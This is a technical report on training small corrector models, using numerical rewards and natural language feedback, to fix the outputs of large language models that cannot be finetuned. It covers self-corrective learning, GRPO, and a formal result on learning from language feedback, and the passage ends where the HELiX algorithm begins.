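# Training correctors with natural language feedback for language models that cannot be finetuned

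## What a corrector is and why the large model stays fixed

A corrector is a language model trained to improve the output of another, usually much larger, language model. The other model, called the base model, does the task, such as writing a summary, a plan or a program. The corrector reads the task or the base model's draft and produces its own text. Training the corrector doesn't change the base model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

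The more direct way to fix a model's mistakes is to finetune it, which means training it further on examples or scores from the task. Correctors are useful when finetuning is unavailable or not worthwhile.

### Why the base model is out of reach

The most obvious obstacle to finetuning is ownership. A closed model runs on its provider's machines, and customers send text in and get text back. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon et al., 2023), a survey of the field, puts the infeasibility of finetuning closed models such as GPT-4 first among the practical obstacles to fixing a model by training it. Some providers sell finetuning as a service, where the customer uploads data and the provider trains a private version of the model, but in late 2026 hardly any of the strongest models are available this way.

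OpenAI is winding down its finetuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting finetuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a finetuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else. A newcomer in late 2026 therefore cannot finetune any OpenAI model, including GPT-6, through the self-serve platform. Existing finetuned models will run only until their base model retires, which is on 14 January 2027 for the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed an earlier shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for finetuned o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

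Anthropic's own interface doesn't offer finetuning. Anthropic's *Glossary*, as of October 2026, refers interested customers to their Anthropic contact, so private arrangements may exist. For a while, customers could finetune Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's most compact model, through Amazon Bedrock, the service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out other companies' models. This became generally available in November 2024, and Bedrock was the only fully managed service for finetuning any Claude model, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). In June 2026, Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. But it had moved to "Legacy" status on 10 March, which rules out new finetuning jobs, and it reached end of life on 10 September in the one region where customers could finetune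 it, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

Google, by contrast, made supervised finetuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from its lighter Flash line, on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The newer Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, came out between 10 and 18 November, and their entries in the same notes cover context length, caching and billing but don't mention tuning. As far as the public documentation shows, then, an ordinary new customer of these three companies can only send text to their top models and receive text back.

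At each step, a language model assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next. Some interfaces that don't give access to the model's weights still return some of these scores along with the text. Proxy-tuning uses the scores to adapt a large model without changing its weights. It takes two copies of a small open model, one finetuned for the task and one not, subtracts the untuned copy's scores from the tuned copy's, and adds the difference to the large model's scores before the next token is chosen. The models have to share a vocabulary, and the method needs the large model's scores at every step, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only text.

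A corrector works with the large model only through text. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to criticise GPT-3's output, and they describe it as a kind of adapter for the strict case in which the two models exchange only text.

Users can finetune open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, but finetuning a large one takes a lot of memory. Finetuning every weight with the usual optimiser takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, or about 2.8 terabytes for a model of GPT-3's estimated size of 175 billion weights. Finetuning a corrector of 1.3 billion weights takes about 21 gigabytes. Akyürek and colleagues add that finetuning creates another copy of the whole network for each task.

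This argument is weaker than the one from closed weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adjusts only a small set of parameters, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes it as cheaper than full finetuning and able to work with less data, but with a lower maximum quality. It also avoids most of the copying, since only those parameters differ from task to task. The training infrastructure can be rented too. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026), Bedrock customers have been able to run reinforcement finetuning on open-weight GPT-OSS and Qwen models since February 2026. For a mid-sized open model, cost alone is therefore not a good enough reason to prefer a corrector.

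One possible reason to keep the large model fixed is that finetuning could damage it. A model that trains hard on one task can get worse at others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Akyürek and colleagues say that their design avoids disturbing the "overall integrity" of a general-purpose model, and Anthropic warns customers to consider how finetuning may affect performance and biases. Both are cautions rather than measurements, and how seriously to take them depends on the model, the data and the length of the training. A corrector does not pose this risk to the base model, because removing the corrector restores exactly the original model.

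### Rewriters, critics and advisors

*Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of a corrector at work, in which the base model has to write a short program that solves a word problem. Jennifer grooms her two dachshunds every day, taking 20 minutes for each, and the program must compute how many hours she spends on this in 30 days. The base model's program multiplies 20 by 2 and then by 30, and prints 1,200. This is the time in minutes, and the correct answer is 20 hours.

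A **rewriter** takes the problem and the faulty program and writes the corrected program itself. Welleck and colleagues trained a rewriter, which on this problem kept the first two lines and added one that divides by 60. A **critic** writes a criticism, such as "convert minutes to hours", and the base model then revises its own program. An **advisor** writes guidance before or during the base model's work. Before there is a draft, it might write "check which unit the question asks for".

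The choice between a rewriter and a critic or advisor determines which skills each model needs. A rewriter must be able to produce the right answer, at least when it starts from a nearly right one. A critic or advisor can be less skilled at the task, but its text helps only if the base model acts on it. Akyürek and colleagues chose GPT-3 as their base model partly for this reason, since earlier work had found that models below roughly 50 billion parameters could not interpret and act on written criticism. That threshold applies to models from 2022, but critics and advisors still depend on the base model's ability to use what they write.

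Terms vary in the literature. Pan and colleagues distinguish a language model that produces the output, a critic model that gives feedback on it, and a refine model that repairs it. Their critic model may return only a number, whereas a critic, as the term is used for correctors, always writes its criticism in words.

### The composition formula

Welleck and colleagues write the joint behaviour of base model and rewriter as a product of two probabilities:

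p(y | x) = Σ_y₀ p₀(y₀ | x) · p_θ(y | y₀, x, f(y₀))

| Symbol | Meaning | In the grooming example |
|---|---|---|
| x | the task | the word problem |
| y₀ | a draft from the base model | the program that prints 1,200 |
| p₀ | the base model, which gives each possible draft a probability | fixed; training never touches it |
| f(y₀) | feedback on the draft, which may be empty | "convert minutes to hours", or nothing |
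| p_θ | the corrector; θ stands for its weights, the only ones that training changes | the small model that adds the division by 60 |
| y | the final output | the program that prints 20 |
| Σ over y₀ | a sum over all drafts the base model might have written | this draft, a correct draft, and every other |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model writes a correct program 30 per cent of the time, and that the corrector repairs 60 per cent of the faulty drafts and leaves 95 per cent of the correct ones intact. Together they are right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 70.5 per cent of the time. The corrector can also spoil correct drafts, which matters more with a better base model because more of its drafts are correct.

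Nobody computes the sum in practice, because there are far too many possible drafts. Welleck and colleagues generate one draft and one correction, which they can feed back to the corrector as the next draft. The feedback f can be a sentence, an error trace from a compiler, or anything else the corrector can take as input.

For a critic the formula needs one more factor. Writing c for the criticism, it becomes

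p(y | x) = Σ_y₀ Σ_c p₀(y₀ | x) · p_θ(c | x, y₀) · p₀(y | x, y₀, c)

and for an advisor that writes its guidance c before any draft exists,

p(y | x) = Σ_c p_θ(c | x) · p₀(y | x, c).

In both cases the fixed model produces the final output y, so we can judge c only by the y that follows from it. Standard training works backwards from the error through every computation that led to it. That is impossible here, because those computations include the fixed model's, and its weights may be inaccessible. Instead, we have to judge y externally and use that judgement to train the corrector.

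### Learning from examples and from scores

The simplest way to train a corrector is supervised finetuning, in which the model sees inputs paired with the desired outputs, called labels. According to Google Cloud, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference between its predictions and the labels. For a rewriter, the input would be the dog-grooming problem and the faulty program, and the label would be the repaired program. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model produces the outputs, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce them. Both methods need a person or a model to supply a good answer.

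Policy-gradient learning needs only a score, called the reward, for each attempt the model makes at the task. The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that did better than expected and lowers it for the rest. The difference between the actual and expected reward, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the change. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the model, and it usually trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Akyürek and colleagues used PPO to train their critic, with the reward given once, at the end of the text.

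Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network. It draws several attempts at the same task and measures each one against the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

R_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. For example, if the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, and one of a rewriter's four attempts at repairing the grooming program gives the right answer, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

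| Attempt | Program prints | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the total by 60 | 20 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Leaves the draft unchanged | 1,200 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Divides the total by 24 | 50 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Divides by 60 but counts only one dog | 10 | 0 | −0.58 |

(Some implementations compute the standard deviation with n − 1 and get 1.5 and −0.5.) Every token of an attempt receives the same credit. In the last attempt, dividing by 60 is the repair the draft needed, but training penalizes it as much as the mistake about the dogs. In the third, the lines that correctly calculate the total minutes lose probability along with the wrong divisor. Such errors tend to cancel, since dividing by 60 appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but only over many groups of attempts. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are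 zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

By contrast, the sentence "convert minutes to hours" locates the fault, implies the repair, and is just as informative when every attempt has failed. Pan and colleagues argue more generally that a scalar often carries too little detail for correction, while feedback in words can identify the shortcoming or suggest the change. A formal result establishes when such feedback reduces the number of trials a learner needs.

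But numbers also have advantages. Running a program and comparing its output with the known answer takes almost no effort, while writing a useful sentence of feedback requires understanding the mistake, and a wrong sentence can mislead the learner. A number can also be used directly in the update, whereas there is no way to compute a mean or standard deviation from four sentences. Pan and colleagues list this as one of the obstacles to training on feedback, since the feedback has to be in a form that an optimiser can use. Language feedback isn't always necessary, either. In the grooming example, the rewriter that added the division by 60 was trained without it, using a value of 1 for correct programs and 0 for incorrect ones.

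### Three places for language

The same sentence, "Convert minutes to hours", could help at three points in this system, so the points are easy to confuse.

Natural language feedback can be the signal that trains the corrector. During training, someone writes feedback on a failed attempt, and some procedure uses it to update the corrector's weights. For instance, a model can revise the attempt according to the feedback, and the revision can serve as a label. After training, the corrector handles new problems without feedback. To find out whether natural language is a better training signal than numbers, one would train two correctors that differ only in the signal and test both without feedback.

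The corrector can also read the sentence as an input while it runs, represented by f(y₀) in the formula. Each new draft then needs a source of feedback, and the benefit may vanish without one. A corrector that does better when given the sentence can evidently use a hint, but that doesn't show whether training it with sentences worked better than training it with a reward would have. These two uses of feedback can be hard to separate in self-corrective learning, the training method of Welleck and colleagues, because the corrector can receive sentences during training as well as in use, yet a numerical value still selects the examples it learns from.

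Finally, the sentence can be what the corrector sends to the base model. Every critic and advisor produces such language, whatever it learned from. Akyürek and colleagues first trained their critic on written criticisms, then used reinforcement learning with a numerical reward, the word overlap between GPT-3's revised answer and a reference answer. If the revisions improve, the critic's sentences are useful to GPT-3, but the critic may have needed only the numerical reward to learn to write them.

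## Self-corrective learning: one corrector trained with and without language feedback

In 2022, Welleck and colleagues trained correctors for three tasks, first with only a numerical score for each output and then with language feedback as well. Their training method, self-corrective learning, was otherwise nearly the same, so this is an early controlled comparison of correctors with and without language feedback. With feedback, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 74.31 to 81.76 per cent, and the other two tasks improved by smaller amounts. It is less clear how much of the gain came from training on language feedback, which depends on how the method works.

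### Finding corrections among the model's own outputs

Faulty drafts usually don't come with corrected versions, so self-corrective learning takes corrections from outputs that models have already produced. If the base model attempts a problem ten times and succeeds twice, each success can serve as a correction for each of the eight failures, giving 16 training examples.

The method needs a value function v that scores how good each output is. In the arithmetic task, the base model writes a short program, and v is 1 if the program prints the right answer and 0 otherwise. In the constraint task, the model must write a sentence that includes certain words, and v is the share of those words that appear. In the toxicity task, the model must continue a piece of text without being offensive, and v comes from Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity.

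Training then goes as follows:

1. The base model writes several outputs for each training task. These form a pool, which also stores each output's value and any feedback on it.
2. The algorithm pairs each output with every higher-valued output for the same task. The worse output is the draft and the better one is the correction.
3. It draws pairs at random, favouring large improvements and similar texts, and trains the corrector to write the correction when given the task, the draft and any feedback.
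4. The current corrector rewrites outputs from the pool. The rewrites receive values and feedback of their own and join the pool, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

This order follows the conference version of *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2023). In the 2022 preprint, the rewriting comes before the pairing.

The value function only selects the pairs. The update itself is ordinary supervised finetuning, not a policy-gradient step.

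### One draw with numbers

Given a task x and a draft y, the algorithm draws the correction y′ with probability

P(y′ | x, y) = exp(α · (v(y′) − v(y)) + β · s(y, y′)) / Z(y)

Here s(y, y′) is the similarity of the two texts, computed with a small off-the-shelf model that compares sentences by meaning. Z(y) is the sum of the exponentials over all available corrections of y, so the probabilities add up to 1. The settings α and β determine how much improvement and similarity count. Favouring similar texts teaches the corrector to edit the draft instead of starting again.

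One of the constraint tasks is to write a sentence with the words "walk", "park", "bench", "dog" and "sit". Suppose the draft is "A dog in a park" and the pool contains three better sentences. The draft has two of the five words, so its value is 0.4. The sentences, similarities and settings in this example are invented.

| Possible correction | Improvement | Similarity | Probability, α = β = 10 | Probability, α = 10, β = 20 |
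|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog sits in a park | 0.2 | 0.9 | 21.2% | 49.5% |
| A dog sits on a bench in a park | 0.4 | 0.8 | 57.6% | 49.5% |
| A man walks through the park with his dog and sits on a bench | 0.6 | 0.5 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

With both settings at 10, the exponents are 11, 12 and 11. The second sentence is therefore e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as either of the others. Doubling β reduces the probability of the third sentence to almost zero, although it is the only one that satisfies every constraint.

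In the arithmetic task, α has no effect. Values there are 0 or 1, so every pair improves by 1, and the factor exp(α) cancels between the numerator and Z(y). The draw then depends only on similarity, so the algorithm is more likely to draw correct programs that are closer to the faulty draft. In the grooming problem, that favours adding a division by 60 over restructuring the whole calculation.

### Results without language feedback

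For arithmetic, Welleck and colleagues finetuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, as the base model, and started the corrector from a copy of it. They tested one round of correction separately on every draft and on only the wrong drafts.

| Problems | Base model | Every draft rewritten | Only wrong drafts rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.00% | 98.33% | 99.17% |
| Four arithmetic datasets | 49.02% | 73.53% | 78.24% |
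| GSM (harder school problems) | 8.57% | 21.26% | 24.22% |

The GSM result beat that of a finetuned GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, which solved 18.80 per cent of the problems. This model is slightly larger than the small base model and corrector combined.

The last two columns also show how often the corrector made a correct program wrong. It always chose the most probable next token, so it should rewrite a given wrong draft identically in both tests. The difference between the columns is then the share of problems where it broke a correct program. On GSM this is 2.96 points. The base model got only 8.57 per cent of the problems right, so the corrector broke about a third of the correct programs. On the four arithmetic datasets it broke about a tenth.

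In the toxicity task, GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and another copy of GPT-2 Large, trained as the corrector, rewrote each one up to three times. The highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.527 to 0.171. PPO and Quark, two reinforcement learning methods that finetune the base model, reached 0.218 and 0.196. The separate corrector therefore reduced toxicity more than finetuning the base model did, at least by the score that all three methods were trained to improve.

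In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of self-correction, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues object that Welleck and colleagues finetuned the corrector more heavily than the base model. Some of the gain over the base model's first answers may come from this extra training, so the comparison can't show that correction improves on the best first answer available. The objection is weaker for a closed model, because the user can't finetune the base model anyway. But the user can still write a better prompt or take a majority vote over several answers, and Kamoi and colleagues ask for comparisons with baselines of this kind.

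### Correcting GPT-3

Welleck and colleagues also used their correctors on GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger than the arithmetic corrector. In some tests, they trained the corrector on the small model's drafts and then used it to correct GPT-3's. In others, both the training and test drafts came from GPT-3 Instruct, a stronger version of GPT-3.

| Base model in the test | GSM score alone | With corrector trained on GPT-Neo's drafts | With corrector trained on GPT-3 Instruct's drafts |
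|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.96% | 24.30% | not reported |
| GPT-3 Instruct | 36.80% | 45.00% | 45.92% |

Training with GPT-3 Instruct added less than one point over training with the small model. The two models seem to make many of the same mistakes in these programs, or at least mistakes that the same repairs fix. A user with a closed model can therefore get drafts from a small open model instead of paying to sample a large pool from the closed one.

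However, these tests used the corrector only on wrong programs. Identifying those required running every program and comparing its output with the known answer, and a user who knows the answer doesn't need the program. Kamoi and colleagues call such setups unrealistic. Their example is RCI prompting, another method that skipped correct answers and so couldn't lower its score by making them wrong.

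This could matter a lot for GPT-3 Instruct. The corrector added 8.2 points by repairing wrong drafts, while 36.8 per cent of the drafts were already right. If it had rewritten every draft and spoiled 22 per cent of the correct ones, the gain would have disappeared. With the small base model, it spoiled about a third of the correct GSM programs. At that rate, GPT-3 Instruct would have dropped to about 32 per cent, below its score without a corrector. The true rate for GPT-3 Instruct may be lower, because better programs may be easier to recognise as correct, but Welleck and colleagues don't report it.

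The improvement for plain GPT-3 holds despite this problem. GPT-3 had only 7 per cent right, so the corrector would have raised the score even if it had spoiled all of those answers. But the final 24.30 per cent is almost the same as the 24.22 per cent that the corrector reached with the small base model. On problems that the base model mostly fails, the corrector's own ability may limit the result, so that a larger base model adds little.

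The toxicity test didn't need an answer key, because the corrector rewrote every output. With a corrector trained only with GPT-2 Large, toxicity fell from 0.182 to 0.025 for GPT-3 and from 0.275 to 0.023 for GPT-3 Instruct. This is better evidence that a corrector can work on a model it wasn't trained with. Removing toxicity is easier than other corrections, though, since the corrector can change the subject. In one example, it replaced a politician's insults about the Trump administration with a remark about a trade agreement.

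### Later tests without an answer key

Two later experiments tried variants of the method without telling the corrector which answers were wrong. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of wrong and right answers to mathematics problems. Asking the model to correct itself lowered its accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent before training, and raised it from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent afterwards.

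Most of this change came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did so on 3.6 per cent of problems, down from 15.8 per cent, while the share of problems where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6 to 5.4 per cent. When Kumar and colleagues added examples in which a right answer stays right, no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the second answers were no more accurate than the first.

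Their version left out much of the original method. A single model wrote both the draft and the correction, and it trained for one round, without adding its own corrections to the pool. Because one model did both jobs, training also changed its first answers. The mistakes it had learned to correct were no longer the ones it made, and it got worse at correcting its own new answers. A separate corrector avoids this problem because the drafts stay the same until someone replaces the base model.

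*Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) kept the repeated rounds, with 500 factual questions for training and another 500 for testing. In the variant closest to self-corrective learning, the original model always wrote the first answers, only strict improvements counted as training examples, and each round continued from the latest corrector. Phi3-mini rose from 29.4 to 37.4 per cent, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B stayed at 21.2. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best over all rounds on the test questions. This variant also paired each draft only with rewrites of that draft, whereas Welleck and colleagues could pair any two outputs for the task.

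Based on these experiments, I think the large arithmetic gains of 2022 don't automatically carry over to other models and tasks, especially when the corrector must itself identify what needs correcting.

### Which parts of the method matter

Welleck and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The arithmetic scores are for the four datasets, with only wrong drafts rewritten.

| Version | Arithmetic | Constraint coverage |
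|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.24% | 94.55% |
| Pairs drawn uniformly | 77.25% | 93.49% |
| Pairs formed without regard to value | 62.35% | 91.76% |

The weighting by improvement and similarity helps by about a point. Requiring the second output to be better than the first matters far more. Without this requirement, constraint coverage is barely above the base model's 91.38 per cent. Arithmetic accuracy still rises from 49.02 to 62.35 per cent, even though the corrector has had no guidance about which programs are better. When only wrong drafts get a second attempt, a rewrite can raise accuracy but not lower it, so a good part of the improvement in such tests may come from having another try.

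Exploration, the step in which the corrector adds its own rewrites to the pool, also matters. Without it, accuracy fell from 99.17 to 89.20 per cent on MultiArith, from 78.24 to 73.49 on the four datasets, and from 23.96 to 17.60 on GSM. A plausible reason is that the base model fails every attempt at some training problems. With values of 0 and 1, those problems yield no pairs, so the corrector learns nothing from them, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. But a corrector that has learned from other problems may solve one of them, and its solution can then serve as the correction for all the earlier failures on that problem.

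### Adding feedback in words

To test language feedback, Welleck and colleagues kept the same algorithm but gave the corrector a sentence of feedback on each draft during training and testing. They produced these sentences differently for each task.

In the toxicity task, Perspective API also scores specific attributes, such as profanity or attacks on someone's identity. During training, the feedback named the attribute whose score fell most between the draft and the chosen correction, as in "decrease toxicity in profanity". Testing had no correction to compare with, so the feedback named the attribute with the highest score in the current draft.

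For the constraint task, the training feedback listed the constraint words that the correction added to the draft, such as "adding constraint word: read". During testing, the feedback listed all the constraint words still missing.

Arithmetic mistakes are too varied for a simple rule, so GPT-3 Instruct wrote the feedback. Its prompt included the problem, the draft program, a correct solution and six examples of feedback on programs. In one problem from Welleck and colleagues, Melanie has 19 dimes and receives 39 from her father and 25 from her mother. The base model's program added 19 and 25. The feedback was that the program had left out the 39, and the corrector added it. If a program was already right, the feedback was "Correct".

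| Measure | Base model | Corrector without feedback | Corrector with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, every draft rewritten | 49.02% | 74.31% | 81.76% |
| Arithmetic, only wrong drafts rewritten | 49.02% | 79.80% | 82.35% |
| Average maximum toxicity (lower is better) | 0.527 | 0.171 | 0.156 |
| Constraint coverage | 91.38% | 94.58% | 95.88% |

Both arithmetic correctors could make up to five corrections here, compared with one in the earlier tests. Without feedback, the extra rounds raised accuracy only from 73.53 to 74.31 per cent when every draft was rewritten. They helped more with feedback, and Welleck and colleagues suggest that the model needs further guidance after two or three corrections.

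### What the comparison mixes together

About two-thirds of the arithmetic gain, which looks like the strongest evidence for language, came from leaving correct programs alone. The gain is 7.45 points when the correctors are given every draft and 2.55 points when they are given only the wrong ones. The feedback made correct programs easy to leave alone by labelling them "Correct", but a score of 1 or 0 could have given the corrector the same information.

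The remaining 2.55 points amount to about 13 problems, if the percentages come from a test set of 510, as I think they do. Welleck and colleagues give no margin of error. Some of those 13 may also be due to leakage, because GPT-3 Instruct saw a correct solution while writing the feedback, during both training and testing. If the feedback says that 39 is missing from a sum of three numbers, the corrector has little left to work out. Welleck and colleagues acknowledge this risk and present the arithmetic result only as a feasibility study.

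In the other two tasks, the feedback doesn't leak solutions, but it helps the corrector in other ways. In the toxicity task, Perspective API supplies the feedback during the test and also grades the final text, so the corrector gets feedback from the tool that scores it. In the constraint task, the feedback contains only what the corrector could find by comparing the required words with the draft. The gain of 1.3 points suggests that a small model benefits from having the omission pointed out, but it is little evidence about learning from language.

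In all three tasks, the corrector had feedback both while it trained and while it was tested. The arithmetic results fill only two of the four cells needed to separate these effects:

| | Tested without feedback | Tested with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without feedback | 74.31% | not reported |
| Trained with feedback | not reported | 81.76% |

If feedback made training itself more effective, a corrector trained with it should still do better after the feedback is removed. This could happen because a corrector that reads good feedback should write more correct programs during exploration, and these become new training examples. In the arithmetic task, the corrector also learned to predict the feedback sentences, which gave it practice in diagnosing mistakes as GPT-3 Instruct did. But a corrector could also come to depend on the feedback and do worse without it. The published results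 fit either possibility.

In every version, with or without language feedback, a numerical value function decided which output counted as the correction. Removing this use of the value function lowered the arithmetic score by 15.9 points, while adding language feedback raised it by 2.55 in the same kind of test, though with five rounds of correction instead of one. The experiment therefore tests language feedback only as an addition to a numerical value, and can't show how well it would work by itself.

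### A cleaner test

A cleaner experiment would start both correctors from the same weights, train them on the same problems for the same number of updates, and allow each the same number of corrections in the test. It would cover all four cells of the table. It would also include a version in which both correctors train on the same pool of pairs, to test whether feedback helps by producing better examples or by making each example more informative.

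The numerical corrector should receive everything in the feedback that a number can express. In arithmetic, this means it gets a right-or-wrong label for each draft whenever the other corrector gets a sentence. Any remaining difference between the two would then come from what the sentence adds to the label. During testing, whoever writes the feedback should not have access to the solution, since a real user wouldn't. The corrector should also rewrite every draft, so that the score includes the drafts it makes worse.

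Testing whether language feedback can replace a reward requires training another corrector on examples made by revising drafts according to the feedback, without a value function to select them. AdviSD, a 2026 method tested with frontier models, addresses the narrower question of what language adds to a reward when training an advisor.

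## When language feedback needs fewer trials than a reward: a formal result

The experiments on self-corrective learning couldn't separate the value of language from the value of leaked solutions and right-or-wrong labels. A mathematical model can, because it specifies exactly what each kind of feedback contains. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*, built such a model. They proved that, by their measure, learning from feedback that includes the information in a reward is no harder than learning from the reward. They also gave examples in which it is exponentially easier. (A later version of the paper has the title *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*.)

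### A lock with a million combinations

Suppose a combination lock has six positions with 10 possible symbols each, so there are 1,000,000 combinations. Someone tries to open it and gets a reply after each try. This example and the figures in the table are this report's own, not Xu and colleagues'.

| Reply after each try | Most tries needed | Average information in the first reply |
|---|---|---|
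| Right or wrong | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 bits |
| The first wrong position | 55 | 0.52 bits |
| The number of correct positions | 55 | 1.45 bits |
| The first wrong position and its correct symbol | 7 | 3.69 bits |
| The whole combination | 2 | 19.93 bits |

With a right-or-wrong reply, each failure rules out a single combination. If the reply identifies the first wrong position, each failure rules out one symbol there. Each of the six positions has at most nine wrong symbols, so there can be as many as 54 failures before the lock opens. If the reply also gives the correct symbol, each failure settles a position, so there are at most six failures.

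The gap widens quickly as the lock grows. A seventh position raises the first figure to 10,000,000 and the second only to 64.

Finding the answer takes no more tries with a score that counts the correct positions than with a sentence that names the first wrong one. After the first try, each new try can change a single position. The score rises if the new symbol is right and falls if the old symbol was right. Each of the six positions needs at most nine changes, so 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 tries are always enough, and cleverer strategies need fewer.

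The number of trials needed depends on how much information each reply contains. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one combination out of a million takes about 20 bits. The reply "wrong" carries almost no information, because it was nearly certain in advance. At first, the count carries more information than the position of the first mistake, even though it is only a number.

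So a more detailed reward can produce much of the gain that we might credit to language. The position of the first mistake can serve as a reward, with 2 points if the mistake comes after two correct symbols. The correct symbol is harder to use this way. We could encode "position 3 should be 7" as 3.7, but a policy-gradient method would treat 3.7 as a better result than 3.2, when the two are different instructions. Language is most useful when the feedback describes what to change, because such instructions can't be ranked from bad to good.

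### Hypotheses and the verifier

In Xu and colleagues' model, an agent attempts the same problem repeatedly and reads feedback after each attempt. Each attempt also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. The reward serves only to measure regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward obtained, summed over all attempts. If opening the lock earns 1 and failing earns 0, regret is the number of failed attempts.

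A hypothesis is a text that describes the problem completely enough to determine the reward for every attempt and the feedback on it. For the lock, each possible combination gives one hypothesis. For a summary, a hypothesis could be a list of the qualities that a good summary needs. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, and Xu and colleagues make three further assumptions:

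1. The agent can work out from any hypothesis what reward an attempt would get.
2. The agent has a verifier, which compares a hypothesis with the feedback on an attempt. It returns a loss of 0 if they are consistent and a positive loss, up to 1, if they are not.
3. The feedback is unbiased. Individual comments may be misleading, but on average no hypothesis fits the feedback better than the one that generated it.

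In the grooming problem, one hypothesis might be that the program should print hours, and another that it should print minutes. Given the feedback "convert minutes to hours", the verifier should return a loss of 0 for the first and a positive loss for the second. A language model could act as the verifier, but then the second assumption holds only if that model understands feedback well enough.

Feedback also has to be connected to the reward. Write r_η(a) for the reward that hypothesis η assigns to attempt a, f_η(a) for the feedback it would produce, and ℓ(a, o, η) for the verifier's loss on feedback o. Feedback is **reward-informative** if there is a constant C such that, for every attempt and every alternative hypothesis η′,

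|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C · E[ℓ(a, o, η′) − ℓ_min]

where E is the average over feedback o drawn from f_η(a), and ℓ_min is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback. In words, if two hypotheses disagree about how good an attempt is, the feedback on that attempt must count against the false one. "This prints minutes, and the question asks for hours" does so. "Remember to check your units", written under every program whether right or wrong, does not.

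### The transfer eluder dimension

The central quantity, the transfer eluder dimension, measures how long an agent can keep reading feedback and still be unsure about the reward for its next attempt. When it is small, a few pieces of feedback are enough to determine the reward for any attempt. It adapts the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards.

Formally, an attempt a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier attempts a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

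Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε², with o drawn from f_η′(aᵢ),

also satisfies

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε.

The first condition means that η fits the feedback η′ would have produced almost as well as any hypothesis can, so we can't tell the two apart from the feedback so far. The second means that the rewards they predict for the next attempt, a, differ by at most ε. If some pair meets the first condition but not the second, a is independent of the earlier attempts, and trying it could still give new information. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some tolerance of at least ε, every attempt is independent of those before it.

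Xu and colleagues calculate it for a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, each drawn from S possibilities. This has the same structure as the lock. With only a right-or-wrong reward, their upper bound grows as S^L. The bound grows as S × L if the feedback identifies the first wrong step, grows as L if the feedback also corrects that step, and stays constant if the feedback gives the whole solution.

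Xu and colleagues' starkest example is a hidden string of L zeros and ones. Finding it with a right-or-wrong reward can require 2^L attempts, which is 1,048,576 for 20 digits. Feedback on every digit reduces the dimension to 1, and the second attempt can be correct. This feedback is supposedly in words, but they note that a list of zeros and ones is equivalent, so this example too is about the information in the feedback rather than its wording.

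They also prove that for any reward-informative feedback, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the eluder dimension for learning from the reward itself, once the verifier's loss is multiplied by C. This follows from the definition of reward-informative feedback, which implies that if the feedback on earlier attempts can't distinguish two hypotheses, their rewards on those attempts are also close. Any sequence of attempts that keeps an agent with feedback uncertain would therefore do the same to an agent that sees only rewards.

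The dimension for language feedback can equal the dimension for the score, in which case the feedback brings no gain. This happens when the feedback only restates the score, as in "this attempt earned 0". The exponential savings come from the particular examples, not from a general theorem about language feedback.

### HELiX

To show that an agent can learn this way, Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm called HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration). After a random first attempt, it repeats these steps:

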